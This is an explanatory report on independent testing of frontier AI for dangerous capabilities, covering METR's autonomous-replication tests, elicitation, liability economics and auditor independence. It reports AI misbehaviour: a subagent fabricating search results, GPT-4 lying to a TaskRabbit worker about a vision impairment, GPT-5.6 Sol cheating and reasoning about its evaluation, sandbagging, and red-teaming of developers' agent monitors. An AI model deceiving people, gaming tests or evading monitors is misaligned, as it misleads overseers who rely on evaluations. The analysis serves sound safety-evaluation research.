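# Independent Testing for Dangerous AI Capabilities and the Incentives of the Developers Who Outsource It

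## What outside testing for dangerous capabilities is, and why it began

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as assisting a biological attack or hacking a network unaided. Developers, the companies that train and release frontier models, run these tests themselves. Since shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, some of them have also let outside organisations, known as third-party evaluators, test their models. Developers can use the results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to add.

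An ordinary AI benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions. Beth Barnes, who founded one of the earliest third-party evaluators, explained to Filan in 2024 how her team's evaluations differ, in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. Her team begins with a threat model, a specific account of how a catastrophe could happen. It asks what an AI model would have to do for that to happen, then builds tasks that stand in for those activities and that a laboratory can run safely and repeatedly. Each step loses some realism, so the evaluator also has to say how much a result proves.

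### The autonomous-replication tests of 2023

Barnes's team, ARC Evals, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. In early 2023 it focused on one ability, autonomous replication, which it defined as an AI's capacity to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. The threat model was roughly that someone steals or leaks a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or an agent runs unnoticed among a developer's millions of customers. The model then earns money, rents servers and spreads until nobody can easily switch it off. The team chose this ability partly because many other disaster scenarios include such a stage.

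The evaluators then identified subtasks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* lists several, including setting up an open-source language model on a new server, running a phishing attack against a particular person, hiding traces on the current server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs service.

A language model only produces text, so the evaluators wrote a small program, called scaffolding, to let it act. The program sent the model a task and a list of commands, and the model replied with its next action. It could run code on a server, write out its reasoning, or delegate part of the task to a new copy of itself. The program carried out the action and returned the result, and the cycle repeated. When an action could do real harm, a researcher intervened. If the model sent a phishing email, for example, the researcher received it and replied as the target.

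One trial used text-davinci-003, then among OpenAI's most capable public models. It was asked to change its own scaffolding so that each prompt would show how much more text it could take in. The model sensibly delegated the first step, finding the relevant lines of code, to a second copy of itself. The second copy ran a search that returned nothing, but it reported finding matches and made up a summary of them. The first copy had only this summary to work from. In other runs, the model deleted the files on its own server. Barnes's team judged that further training on the task would not fix a model so confused about its situation.

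A program could check whether the model had completed some of the tasks, but for others a person had to read the record and decide. In the team's fuller report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), human graders assessed four agents on 12 tasks, marking each task complete, partially complete or not complete. Barnes acknowledged that this left room for evaluator bias, and her remedy was to write the procedure down in as much detail as possible. According to OpenAI, ARC's preliminary tests found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown in the wild.

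Both models and tests have advanced a lot since then. In June 2026, METR, the successor to ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the longest software task it could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. The estimates ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the model's frequent cheating, and METR considered none of them robust (METR, 2026).

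### Elicitation and false negatives

A single success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure is harder to interpret because the evaluator may have worded the prompt badly or withheld a tool that a determined user would supply. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. TIME reported that METR's elicitation included searching for the prompts that produced the best performance, giving the model useful tools, and training it further on skills that replication would require.

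When elicitation is inadequate, a test can miss a dangerous capability that the model has, an error called a false negative. The GPT-4 test could have produced one because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) and never had the version that OpenAI released. That version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and weaknesses in these areas had helped limit the earlier versions. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version with its own fine-tuning.

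The evaluators tried to make up for the missing access by hand. They reminded the model of instructions it had forgotten, corrected it when it referred to text that was not there, and acted as its web browser because it handled websites badly. They expected developers to fix these faults soon. If the model still failed at a later step with this help, the negative result had some margin of safety. Barnes told Filan that the team had also forecast how quickly the public would discover GPT-4 abilities that the tests had missed, and that the surprises were at the low end of the forecast. This gives the negative result some support, though she still did not rule out that an untried technique might overturn it.

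Too much help leads to the opposite mistake, because the results may reflect the evaluator's ingenuity rather than the model's ability. For example, in the best-known episode of the GPT-4 test, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. But the evaluators had hinted to the model that the worker might be useful, and Barnes said they had never regarded the exchange as significant. A more rigorous method is to develop prompts and tools on one set of tasks and count only the results on another. With 50 tasks, an evaluator might use 10 for development and score the model on the other 40.

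A model can also cause false negatives by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. Barnes thought this implausible in the models of 2024 because they were not capable enough to scheme, but she expected that to change. Two years later, METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. This makes a poor score harder to trust, although it does not establish that the model hid any ability.

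### Thresholds and mitigations

Test results reduce risk only if someone acts on them, so evaluators and developers tie them to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said that stronger mitigations are required. Mitigations are measures that lower the risk from a model, including safeguards, tighter security, retraining and delay. ARC Evals suggested in 2023 that a model that could replicate autonomously might have to meet requirements for protection against theft, monitoring that would catch unintended actions quickly, and alignment, meaning that it behaves as its users and developers intend.

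Barnes, ARC's head Paul Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk had been working since late 2022 on what developers should promise. They first considered a common standard that would prescribe specific mitigations for specific test results, but developers differed too much for that. Google, for example, already had teams and isolated machines to guard sensitive data, while OpenAI would have had to build something similar. The group settled on what became known as responsible scaling policies, in which each developer states its own thresholds and the conditions under which it will stop building more capable models. Anthropic published the first, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents.

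A developer with such a policy sets the threshold and often tests its own models against it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic explained that its testing had informed its decision to deploy the model under AI Safety Level 3, one of the company's graded sets of safeguards. Outside evaluators may also use a developer's threshold. METR, for example, concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold that OpenAI had defined for AI self-improvement.

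### Who does the testing

The developers' own staff have the fullest access to a model, and OpenAI has a dedicated Preparedness team to test for dangerous capabilities. A small field of outside testers has grown alongside them. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes legislation on independent verification, told NPR in September 2026 that the field had a few dozen organisations worldwide (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*).

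Many outside testers are, or began as, non-profits. METR tests mainly whether models can act autonomously, Apollo Research looks for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend), and SecureBio measures models' knowledge useful for biological weapons. Transluce studies model behaviour, and its head of governance chairs the evaluators' industry group. Among commercial firms, Irregular tests for hacking ability, and the consultancy Accenture has agreed to supply Anthropic with embedded evaluators, with access much like an employee's. The main government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions work with both.

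Outside testers need the developer's invitation to examine a model before its release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. It produced the other three, on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, without company involvement.

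### Tests, reviews and audits

News reports and company statements often treat "external testing" and "auditing" as a single activity. In an independent evaluation, outsiders apply their own methods to a model and estimate for themselves what it can do. ARC's work on GPT-4 was an early, incomplete example.

Outsiders may instead review tests that the developer has run. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous it could become if a malicious user retrained it. Few outside organizations have the equipment for the large training runs this required, so OpenAI ran the experiments itself and shared its methods and results with outside assessors over several weeks. It changed its procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for declining others. Such a review can expose a weak method or an overconfident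 inference, but the reviewers still depend on the developer's data and may never query the model themselves.

An auditor usually examines the company, checking whether its security, monitoring and decisions match a standard or its own promises, and outsiders can rely on the auditor to report what it finds. METR has declined to call itself an auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements, had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release. It attached a similar warning to its GPT-5.6 Sol report, because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information.

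Some recent work comes closer to an audit. METR's *Updates* records that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and that in October METR announced a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. They tested the companies' defences, which a test of the model alone would not examine.

### Why Barnes wanted a neutral evaluator

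Barnes had worked on safety and forecasting at OpenAI for three years when she decided to leave in the summer of 2022. She told TIME that she left because she thought a neutral third party should be developing AI evaluations, and because, as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, she expected to be more comfortable and more effective arguing for safety from outside. She started ARC Evals alone that year. In September 2023 the group announced that it would separate from ARC, and in December it became a standalone non-profit under the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

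Her case for evaluation rested on a guess that if a company built a catastrophically dangerous AI, it would probably not have meant to. It might have wrongly believed the system was safe, or it might have known the risk and gone ahead for fear that a competitor would do something just as dangerous. A trustworthy test would correct the mistaken belief. If the test was also concrete enough to write into an agreement, competitors could all promise to take a given precaution once a model reached a given result, and each would have less reason to fear that caution would make it lose the race.

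Barnes expected developers to accept such terms more readily than their conduct at the time suggested. She argued that any reasonable person would sign a commitment that applied only when a model was truly dangerous. In her view, developers held back because the measurements were poor and they found it hard to trust an auditor, and better tests would ease both worries. She also thought the disagreement over how soon danger would arrive could help, since a developer that thought it was far off could accept a condition it did not expect to meet for years. She expected friendly companies to adopt the standard first, after which governments could make it compulsory.

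This forecast was partly right, since leading developers did publish conditional commitments in the form of responsible scaling policies. But a promise that is easy to make because its condition looks distant is weak evidence of what a company will do when a model nears the threshold. By then, a delay may mean losing revenue and letting a rival take the lead.

ARC Evals had argued that the decision to develop or release a catastrophically risky AI "can't lie only with the company that creates it". But in 2024 Barnes told Filan that METR had no power to tell developers what to do. An outside evaluator could search for the danger, but the developer still decided what to do next and would pay for any safeguard or delay. Barnes's argument applies to a developer that is mistaken about the risk and to one that feels pushed by its rivals. It is less useful for understanding how handing over the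 search might itself change a developer's conduct, including whether the developer still has reason to reduce the danger if someone else is looking for it.

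## What gives a developer reason to reduce risk, and how outsourcing the test changes it

A self-interested developer will pay for a mitigation if it costs less than the losses it saves the developer. A dangerous model can cause the developer losses even if it never hurts anyone, because a test may expose the danger and the developer may then have to delay the model, repair it or give up some of its uses. If the test misses the danger, the developer bears some share of the harm that follows. A better outside tester makes discovery more likely and an accident less likely. This gives the developer more reason to be careful only if discovery would cost it more than an accident.

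### An illustrative model

The following calculation is an illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary. Let h be the chance that an AI model is dangerous, given the developer's mitigations. A test catches a dangerous model with probability q, which costs the developer K in lost revenue, repairs and bad publicity. If the test misses the danger, the model causes an expected harm of H. The developer bears a share s of this harm through legal damages, lost customers and other losses, so a missed danger costs it sH.

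The developer's expected loss is h × [qK + (1 − q)sH]. Mitigation reduces the loss by reducing h, so:

gain from mitigation = (fall in h) × [qK + (1 − q)sH]

Raising q shifts weight inside the brackets from sH to K, so the gain changes in proportion to K − sH. A better test therefore strengthens the developer's incentive to reduce risk only if K exceeds sH. If K is smaller, a better test replaces some accidents with discoveries that cost the developer less, so the developer saves less by preventing the danger.

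Suppose mitigation costs 3 and cuts h from 10% to 4%. Suppose also that the developer's own test catches 50% of dangerous models and an outside test catches 80%.

| K | sH | Test | q | Gain from mitigation | Does mitigation pay at a cost of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | In-house | 0.5 | 3.00 | Breaks even |
| 60 | 40 | Outside | 0.8 | 3.36 | Yes |
| 20 | 40 | In-house | 0.5 | 1.80 | No |
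| 20 | 40 | Outside | 0.8 | 1.44 | No |
| 60 | 10 | In-house | 0.5 | 2.10 | No |
| 60 | 10 | Outside | 0.8 | 3.00 | Breaks even |

When K is 60, the outside test makes mitigation worthwhile for the developer. When K is 20, mitigation is not worthwhile under either test, and the outside test makes it even less so. The public is still safer with the outside test, because the chance that the model is dangerous and nobody notices falls from 5% to 2%, while the chance that it is dangerous stays at 10%.

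Some loss of incentive is reasonable, because mitigation achieves less when a test would have caught the danger anyway. If the total harm H is 1,000, mitigation saves the public 30 under the in-house test and 12 under the outside test. But 12 is still four times the mitigation cost of 3, while the developer with K at 20 gains only 1.44, less than half that cost.

A better test can also leave the public worse off. Suppose K is still 20 but mitigation costs only 1.6. The developer mitigates under its own test, which leaves a 2% chance of an undetected danger. If it switches to an outside test that catches 70% of dangers, its gain from mitigation falls to 1.56, below its cost. The developer stops mitigating, and the chance of an undetected danger rises to 3%. The outside test would have to catch at least 80% to make up for the lost mitigation.

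These figures assume that the developer acts on every danger a test reveals. Suppose instead that it mitigates none of them and releases half of the dangerous models the test catches. The chance that it releases a dangerous model is then 7.5% with the in-house test and 6% with the outside one. The outside test still lowers the risk, but two-thirds of the risk that remains comes from dangers the test found.

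The outside test may also be worse than the developer's own, since q depends heavily on elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common memory error in software). With better scaffolding from another project, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt. An outside evaluator with poor tools or limited access, as ARC had with GPT-4, might have a q of only 0.3. With K at 60 and sH at 40, switching to that evaluator would cut the gain from mitigation to 2.76, and the developer would no longer mitigate. The chance of an undetected danger would be 7%.

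The last two rows of the table show the effect of a liability shield, which legally protects a developer from damages if it passes an approved check. If the shield cuts sH from 40 to 10, the gain under the outside test drops from 3.36 to 3.0, which is what the developer had with its own test and no shield. In this example, a government that offered the shield to persuade developers to accept outside testing would lose the whole improvement in their incentive to mitigate, though it would still have the better test.

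### What determines the two costs

Customers supply some of the pressure in sH, at least for everyday failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot could give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such failures damage the agencies' reputations, so the agencies will pay more for a safer model. This gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even if nobody blames it for the failures. But the provider bargains with each agency over the fee and keeps only part of the value its safety work creates, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

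Tsoy's analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, which this market pressure would probably reduce much less. A travel agency has good reason to pay for a chatbot that will not embarrass it, but little reason to pay extra to protect strangers from a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Contracts may also reduce the developer's liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability, claims in a model bill that developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to business customers who have limited ability to test the underlying model.

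Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, derive how far a developer's decisions depart from the public interest when the developer bears only part of the harm. In their model, an AI product harms N households equally, and the developer suffers χ times as much as one household. A planner who counted everyone's losses would withdraw the product once the total expected harm exceeded its benefit to users. The developer compares only its own loss with its revenue. If both hold the same beliefs about the risk, the developer tolerates (N + χ)/χ times as much expected harm as the planner. For example, with 960 households and a χ of 40, the developer would bear 4% of the harm, as in the illustration above, and tolerate 25 times as much expected harm as the planner.

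Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic about risk than the rest of society. A developer uses its own estimate of h to decide whether mitigation is worthwhile. If it believes mitigation would cut the danger from 1% to 0.4%, rather than from 10% to 4%, it expects only a tenth of the gain. An early test could correct the estimate, as Barnes hoped. The formula omits this benefit because it treats h as known.

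Competition affects K because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. That prospect can make mitigation in advance more attractive. But mitigation may take time too, and a developer in a race will be tempted to release a model despite a bad result. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company cuts corners because it cannot trust the others to be careful, even if all would prefer to slow down.

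A developer that is free to ignore a result will choose whichever option loses it less, so K cannot exceed what it would lose by releasing the model with the warning on record. An outside evaluator with no power over the release can increase that loss only indirectly, for example by making the warning public or harder to dispute, while a regulator can increase it directly. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that a regulator require a limited trial of a sufficiently uncertain product, then use the results to decide whether the developer may sell it widely or must withdraw it.

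### Why liability stops growing for catastrophes

Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would raise s to 1, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this limit weakens the incentive to take care. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and spend too little on running it safely.

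Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the probability of an accident, and L the loss from an accident. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. Suppose an injurer is strictly liable (liable whether or not it was careless), is indifferent to risk, and has assets y smaller than L. It will minimise x + p(x)y, so it will take less care than is best for society, and none if y is low enough. Because L does not appear in the second expression, the injurer has no more reason to prevent a loss of 100y than a loss of 2y.

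A catastrophe could cost far more than even the largest developers own. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). If a developer worth that much caused a comparable disaster, it could pay about 6% of the cost by turning its whole value into cash. In practice it could pay less, since few investors would value it so highly after such an event.

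The limit on what a company can pay matters less under a negligence rule, which makes the company liable only if it took less than due care. Taking due care then removes the liability entirely, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. Shavell showed that some companies will therefore take due care under a negligence rule even though they could not pay for all the harm. For this to work with frontier AI, courts would have to decide what counts as due care for dangers that nobody has yet experienced.

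Insurance does not automatically solve the problem either. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go toward losses that victims would otherwise bear, so they may prefer not to insure. A government can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this tends to improve incentives only when insurers can observe how much care their customers take. Otherwise, the cover weakens the incentive to take care. A good outside evaluator might give insurers some of the information they need.

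Since damages alone cannot give a developer enough reason to prevent a catastrophe, much of the incentive has to come from K. K also has a limit, but the developer bears it before the accident, while it still has customers and assets. Chen and Hua, writing in *The Economic Journal*, conclude that liability alone cannot produce the right amount of research into reducing extreme AI risks, and that regulation limiting those risks can do better. Guerreiro and colleagues similarly find that when they cap what a developer can pay, charges for harm that has occurred no longer lead to the right decision, but their system of testing and approval still does.

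The quality of the test also matters more when liability is weak. In the table, switching to the outside test adds 0.36 to the gain from mitigation when sH is 40 and 0.90 when sH is 10. The total incentive is still lower when sH is 10, so a better test only partly makes up for weak liability.

Developers may also have non-financial reasons to reduce risk. Their founders and staff would face the same catastrophe as everyone else, and some of them care about preventing it for its own sake. If developers' spending on mitigation kept rising with the possible harm, well beyond anything they could be made to pay, that would suggest that the limit on liability does not govern their behaviour. Equal spending by rich and poor developers against the same danger would also suggest this.

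### Working to the test

A developer can choose among many mitigations, and a test measures the effects of only some of them, but the formula treats mitigation as a single activity. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when someone has several tasks and an employer can measure only some of the results. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills in the exam.

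In the central version of their model, the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, however it is divided among tasks. A larger reward for one task therefore draws effort away from the others. The harder it is to measure the neglected tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be. The best contract may even be a fixed wage when the employer can measure part of the work accurately.

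K is a penalty for failing the test, so it gives a developer reason to do whatever helps the model pass. A developer facing a test of biological knowledge might put its safety budget into making the model refuse questions about dangerous viruses, and spend less on protecting the model's weights from theft or monitoring how its own staff use the model. Raising K could reduce the danger that the evaluator measures while increasing others.

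A developer can also spend money on lowering q, for example by training the model to fail the kinds of task that an evaluator uses while leaving the underlying ability for a determined user to recover. Lowering q saves the developer h × (fall in q) × (K − sH), which is positive only when K exceeds sH. A better test encourages mitigation under the same condition, so whenever it does, the developer also has a financial reason to defeat the test.

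In the illustration with K at 60 and sH at 40, a developer that mitigates under the outside test has a total expected cost of 5.24: 3 for the mitigation and 2.24 for the remaining danger. If it instead used manipulation to bring q back down to 0.5, its total would be 5.0 plus the cost of the manipulation, so manipulation would be cheaper than mitigation if it cost less than 0.24. With the liability shield, which lowers sH to 10, the developer would pay up to 1.5 for the same manipulation.

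Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards for results, and the remaining tasks to another whose pay depends less on results. A developer could organise its safety staff this way. Hiring an outside evaluator does not divide the tasks like this, because the evaluator takes over only the measuring. The developer still handles both the measured and unmeasured mitigations, and is still under pressure to favour the measured ones. Outsourcing may also affect how responsible the developer's staff feel for safety.

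An evaluator can keep some tasks secret to check whether a developer has tailored its mitigations to the test. If mitigated models were as safe on the secret tasks as on those the developer knew about, there would be little sign of manipulation. The broader claim that a higher K draws money away from other protections would be wrong if developers kept up their spending on security and internal monitoring as the penalties for a bad test result grew. Testing that claim would require access to their budgets.

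### Reasons not to look

Whether a developer prefers a better test also depends on K and sH. When K is 60 and sH is 40, its total expected cost is 5.0 with its own test and 5.24 with the better outside one, so it would rather keep the weaker test. When K is 20, it does not mitigate and its expected cost falls from 3.0 to 2.4 if it uses the outside test, so it would invite the evaluator in. A developer that is allowed to choose its tester is thus most willing to accept a better one when doing so weakens its incentive to mitigate. Whether a voluntary invitation is a sign of caution therefore depends partly on what the developer expects to lose if the evaluator finds something.

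The law can add to the reluctance. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the threat of liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks from their models. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society depends heavily on developers to discover those risks. A person who sues for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. A test report that warned of the danger could help prove this, so the company might prefer not to have one written.

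This fear should matter most to a developer that expects to release the model whatever the test finds, because a record of dangers it ignored would expose it to liability. If a bad result would lead the developer to fix the model or hold it back, there would be less harm to sue over, and the report would be evidence of its care. This distinction helps reconcile Ramakrishnan's argument with the contrary claim in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers.

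Avoiding a test also does not always protect a company from liability. Under strict liability, a company owes damages for the harm it caused whether or not it knew of the danger. A court applying a negligence rule could decide that a careful company would have run the test. But these pressures are weakest for catastrophes, because the company expects to pay only a fraction of the damages. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event is not enough, and that government institutions or credibly neutral outside experts need the power to ensure that developers investigate.

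The published safety reports show that fear of liability does not stop developers from testing altogether, but they leave out the tests developers decided against. Better evidence would come from a change in the law that increased some developers' liability for known dangers but not others'. If the affected developers kept commissioning equally thorough tests and keeping equally full records, the argument that liability leads developers to avoid learning about dangers would fail. A fall in testing would support that argument, especially if the developers cut back most on tests for dangers they had no plan to fix.

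### Alarming results as advertisement

So far K has been a cost, but a developer might benefit from a frightening result. A model that can break into well-defended computers is probably also good at ordinary programming, and a customer or investor may care more about the programming. If the publicity is worth more to the developer than the delay and repairs cost, K is negative. Suppose K is −10 and sH is 40. The developer's gain from mitigation is 0.9 under the in-house test. It is zero under the outside test, because the expected benefit of a frightening result equals the expected cost of an accident. A test that caught more than the outside test does would give the developer a reason to leave the danger in place.

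Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that such incentives already shape the field. He considers it obvious that results showing OpenAI's models scheming and planning help the company's claims to be on track to artificial general intelligence. Developers can encourage such findings by choosing what access to give evaluators and what to feature in their system cards. Evaluators have their own reasons to go along, since the press and social media give far more attention to what a model could do than to how often it does it. Leicht worries that the public will come to see evaluations as part of the developers' marketing.

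Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that critics had long made a similar charge against Anthropic, accusing it of "doom marketing", or promoting its products by describing how dangerous they are. Days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, Anthropic had suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. The timing invites suspicion, but neither the charge nor Leicht's essay shows that alarming results have won a developer any customers or investment.

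The advertising value probably also depends on what the evaluator tested. A developer can advertise that its model finds software flaws better than most experts and still pay for safeguards that keep criminals from using it. The alarming capability score does not weaken the case for the safeguards and may strengthen it. A report that the safeguards failed would be much harder to advertise. A negative K is therefore more plausible for tests of raw capability than for tests of safeguards.

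One could test whether alarming results work as advertisements by comparing how customers and investors responded to models of similar general ability but different danger scores. Ability needs to be similar because a dangerous result usually arrives with news of a more capable product. If sales and valuations fell or did not change after the worse scores came out, the claim would be wrong. Evidence that developers tried to keep such results out of their system cards would also count against it.

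Even if K starts out positive, it may shrink each time a developer releases a model despite a warning and no great harm follows. Leicht, whose example at the time was OpenAI's o1 model, imagined a later debate about whether a bad result should stop a release. Opponents would point out that evaluators had worried about o1, that OpenAI had released it anyway, and that no great harm had followed. The evaluators might have been worried about where the technology was heading, but the release would still look like proof that developers could safely ignore them.

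Leicht proposes that evaluations end with a recommendation, ranging from not releasing the model to releasing it without limits, and that they state whether the concern is about this model or its successors. Someone other than the evaluator could make the recommendation. A developer that released a model against clear advice would find it harder to present the warning as praise for its product. A false alarm would also be easier to identify and hold against whoever raised it.

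## What separating the tester from the developer does for the honesty of the result

How often a test catches a dangerous model depends on the testers as well as their tools. Testers have to decide what to look for, try hard enough to find it, recognise it and report it to whoever controls the release. An employee of the developer may do each of these things differently from an outsider with the same tools. Supporters of separation give several reasons to expect a more honest result from the outsider, some much stronger than others.

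### Staff who gain from a clean result

An employee who tests the developer's model may own shares that could rise in value after a successful launch, have colleagues waiting for the test to finish, and report to a manager who decides on promotions. These pressures can bias the result even if no one lies, because the tester makes many small decisions in a dangerous-capability evaluation, such as how many attempts to allow the model and whether a half-finished task counts.

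Suppose a test flags a dangerous model 80% of the time. A tester who wants the launch to go ahead reruns the test after an alarm, in case something went wrong, but never after a clean result. If the runs are independent and the tester reports only the last one, the test catches 64% of dangerous models. A third run after a second alarm lowers the figure to 51%.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that commercial deadlines can pressure safety teams to narrow a test or approve a model too early. Members of a close-knit team may also keep their doubts to themselves. An outsider with no shares in the developer and no launch date to meet has less reason to compromise the assessment or withhold doubts. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, so they have some interest in this conclusion.

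But a developer's managers also need accurate results, and they can protect honest testing in-house. They could pay testers without giving them equity, have them report directly to the board, and decide in advance when a rerun is acceptable. Outside evaluators may also hesitate to deliver bad news if they hope to be invited back. Internal protections could therefore do much to keep results honest when managers want to know the truth. They are weakest when managers would prefer a clean result, and the public usually cannot tell which of these the managers want.

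### Effort in adversarial tests

In an adversarial test, the tester tries to get past a model's safeguards or bring out an ability the model does not normally show. If the attempt fails, the safeguards may be strong or the tester may not have tried very hard.

If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and the test never raises a false alarm, a clean result from a tester who catches 80% of dangers lowers that chance to about 2%. A clean result from a tester who catches 30% lowers it only to about 7%. Both testers would report that they had attacked the model and found nothing. An insider who would rather not find a problem can stop after the obvious attacks, and no record will show the attacks they skipped. An outsider who built a reputation by breaking systems has more reason to keep going.

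Brundage and colleagues point out that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. This is good evidence that a second team finds problems the first one missed or left alone, but weaker evidence about the developers' motives, because a new team inside the company might have found them too.

Effort also requires time and knowledge of the model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote after about a year of work, allows one to two weeks for a standard round of tests and several weeks for the most thorough. The institute described rigorous testing on tight pre-release schedules as a key challenge. An insider who works half-heartedly on a model for months may find more than an eager outsider does in two weeks. A developer could also pay its in-house testers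 a bonus for each flaw they find.

A developer could fairly compare its own testers with an outside team by planting known weaknesses in a test version of its model and counting how many each team finds. Without such a comparison, the case for using outside testers is clearest when both teams would have similar time and access.

### Vouching for evidence the public cannot see

A developer cannot safely publish everything it knows about a model's dangers. A detailed account of how the model might help build a biological weapon, for example, could help someone build one. The developer can publish a reassuring conclusion without the evidence, but a developer with worrying evidence could publish the same conclusion, so a sceptical reader has little reason to trust it. An outsider who has seen the evidence and has less to gain from a reassuring conclusion is easier to believe.

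Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the term "evidence-laundering" in a set of notes on the forum LessWrong for cases where an assessor's conclusion depends on facts that it leaves out of its report. He does not mean the term as a criticism. It applies when an assessor reports only that private evidence looks reassuring, but not when the assessor states a plain fact and asks readers to believe it.

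The public then has to trust the assessor, which may know only what the developer chose to show it. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice in AI at the lowest. The AI Security Institute thought the science too immature for independent evaluators to certify that a system was safe.

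A speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* warned that audits could become "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence". The danger is greatest when an outsider gives a general assurance based on evidence that the developer selected. Readers have to take much less on trust when the outsider makes a narrower claim, such as that it got past a particular safeguard in three days. Publishing more of the evidence would further reduce the need for trust. Buck regards the choice between laundering and transparency as the central strategic question.

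### Comparing developers and choosing the risks

When developers test their own models, one model may appear more dangerous than another only because its testers tried harder. This effect can be large, as GPT-4 Turbo's two very different scores on buffer overflows showed. A single evaluator can give every model the same tasks, tools and time. Brundage and colleagues argue that this would also help careful developers commercially. Without a reliable comparison, a careless developer can make the same safety claims at lower cost, and customers cannot tell which developer is more careful.

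Testing every model the same way may still be unfair, since a prompt or tool that works well for one model may work badly for another. An evaluator that adapts its methods to each model can bring out more of that model's abilities, but the scores become harder to compare. The AI Security Institute listed this as a question it had yet to settle.

Comparison can also make developers less willing to share information. Buck thinks an assessor that mainly wants to put pressure on companies should make comparison easy, but one that needs their secrets to estimate the overall risk should probably avoid it. He says METR deliberately made comparison very difficult in its Frontier Risk Report. Penalising secretive developers can also damage an assessor's credibility. The ranking project AI Lab Watch at first gave Google a poor security score because Google disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind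 staff told others that this made the project less credible to them. Comparison therefore works best for tests of a model's abilities, which require fewer company secrets than security reviews.

A developer could also run every test honestly and still give a misleading picture by testing only for risks it expected to handle well. The AI Security Institute lists the freedom to choose which risks to test for as a benefit of independence, and adds that government evaluators can draw on national-security information. The institute looked for critical risks where government expertise would help and its work would not duplicate others'. It chose chemical, biological and cyber misuse, harm to individuals and society, AI systems acting on their own, and the strength of safeguards.

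Developers can let independent testers choose some of the tests. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked subject-matter experts to devise their own biological scenarios and try them on a version of the model that refused no requests. The experts then scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

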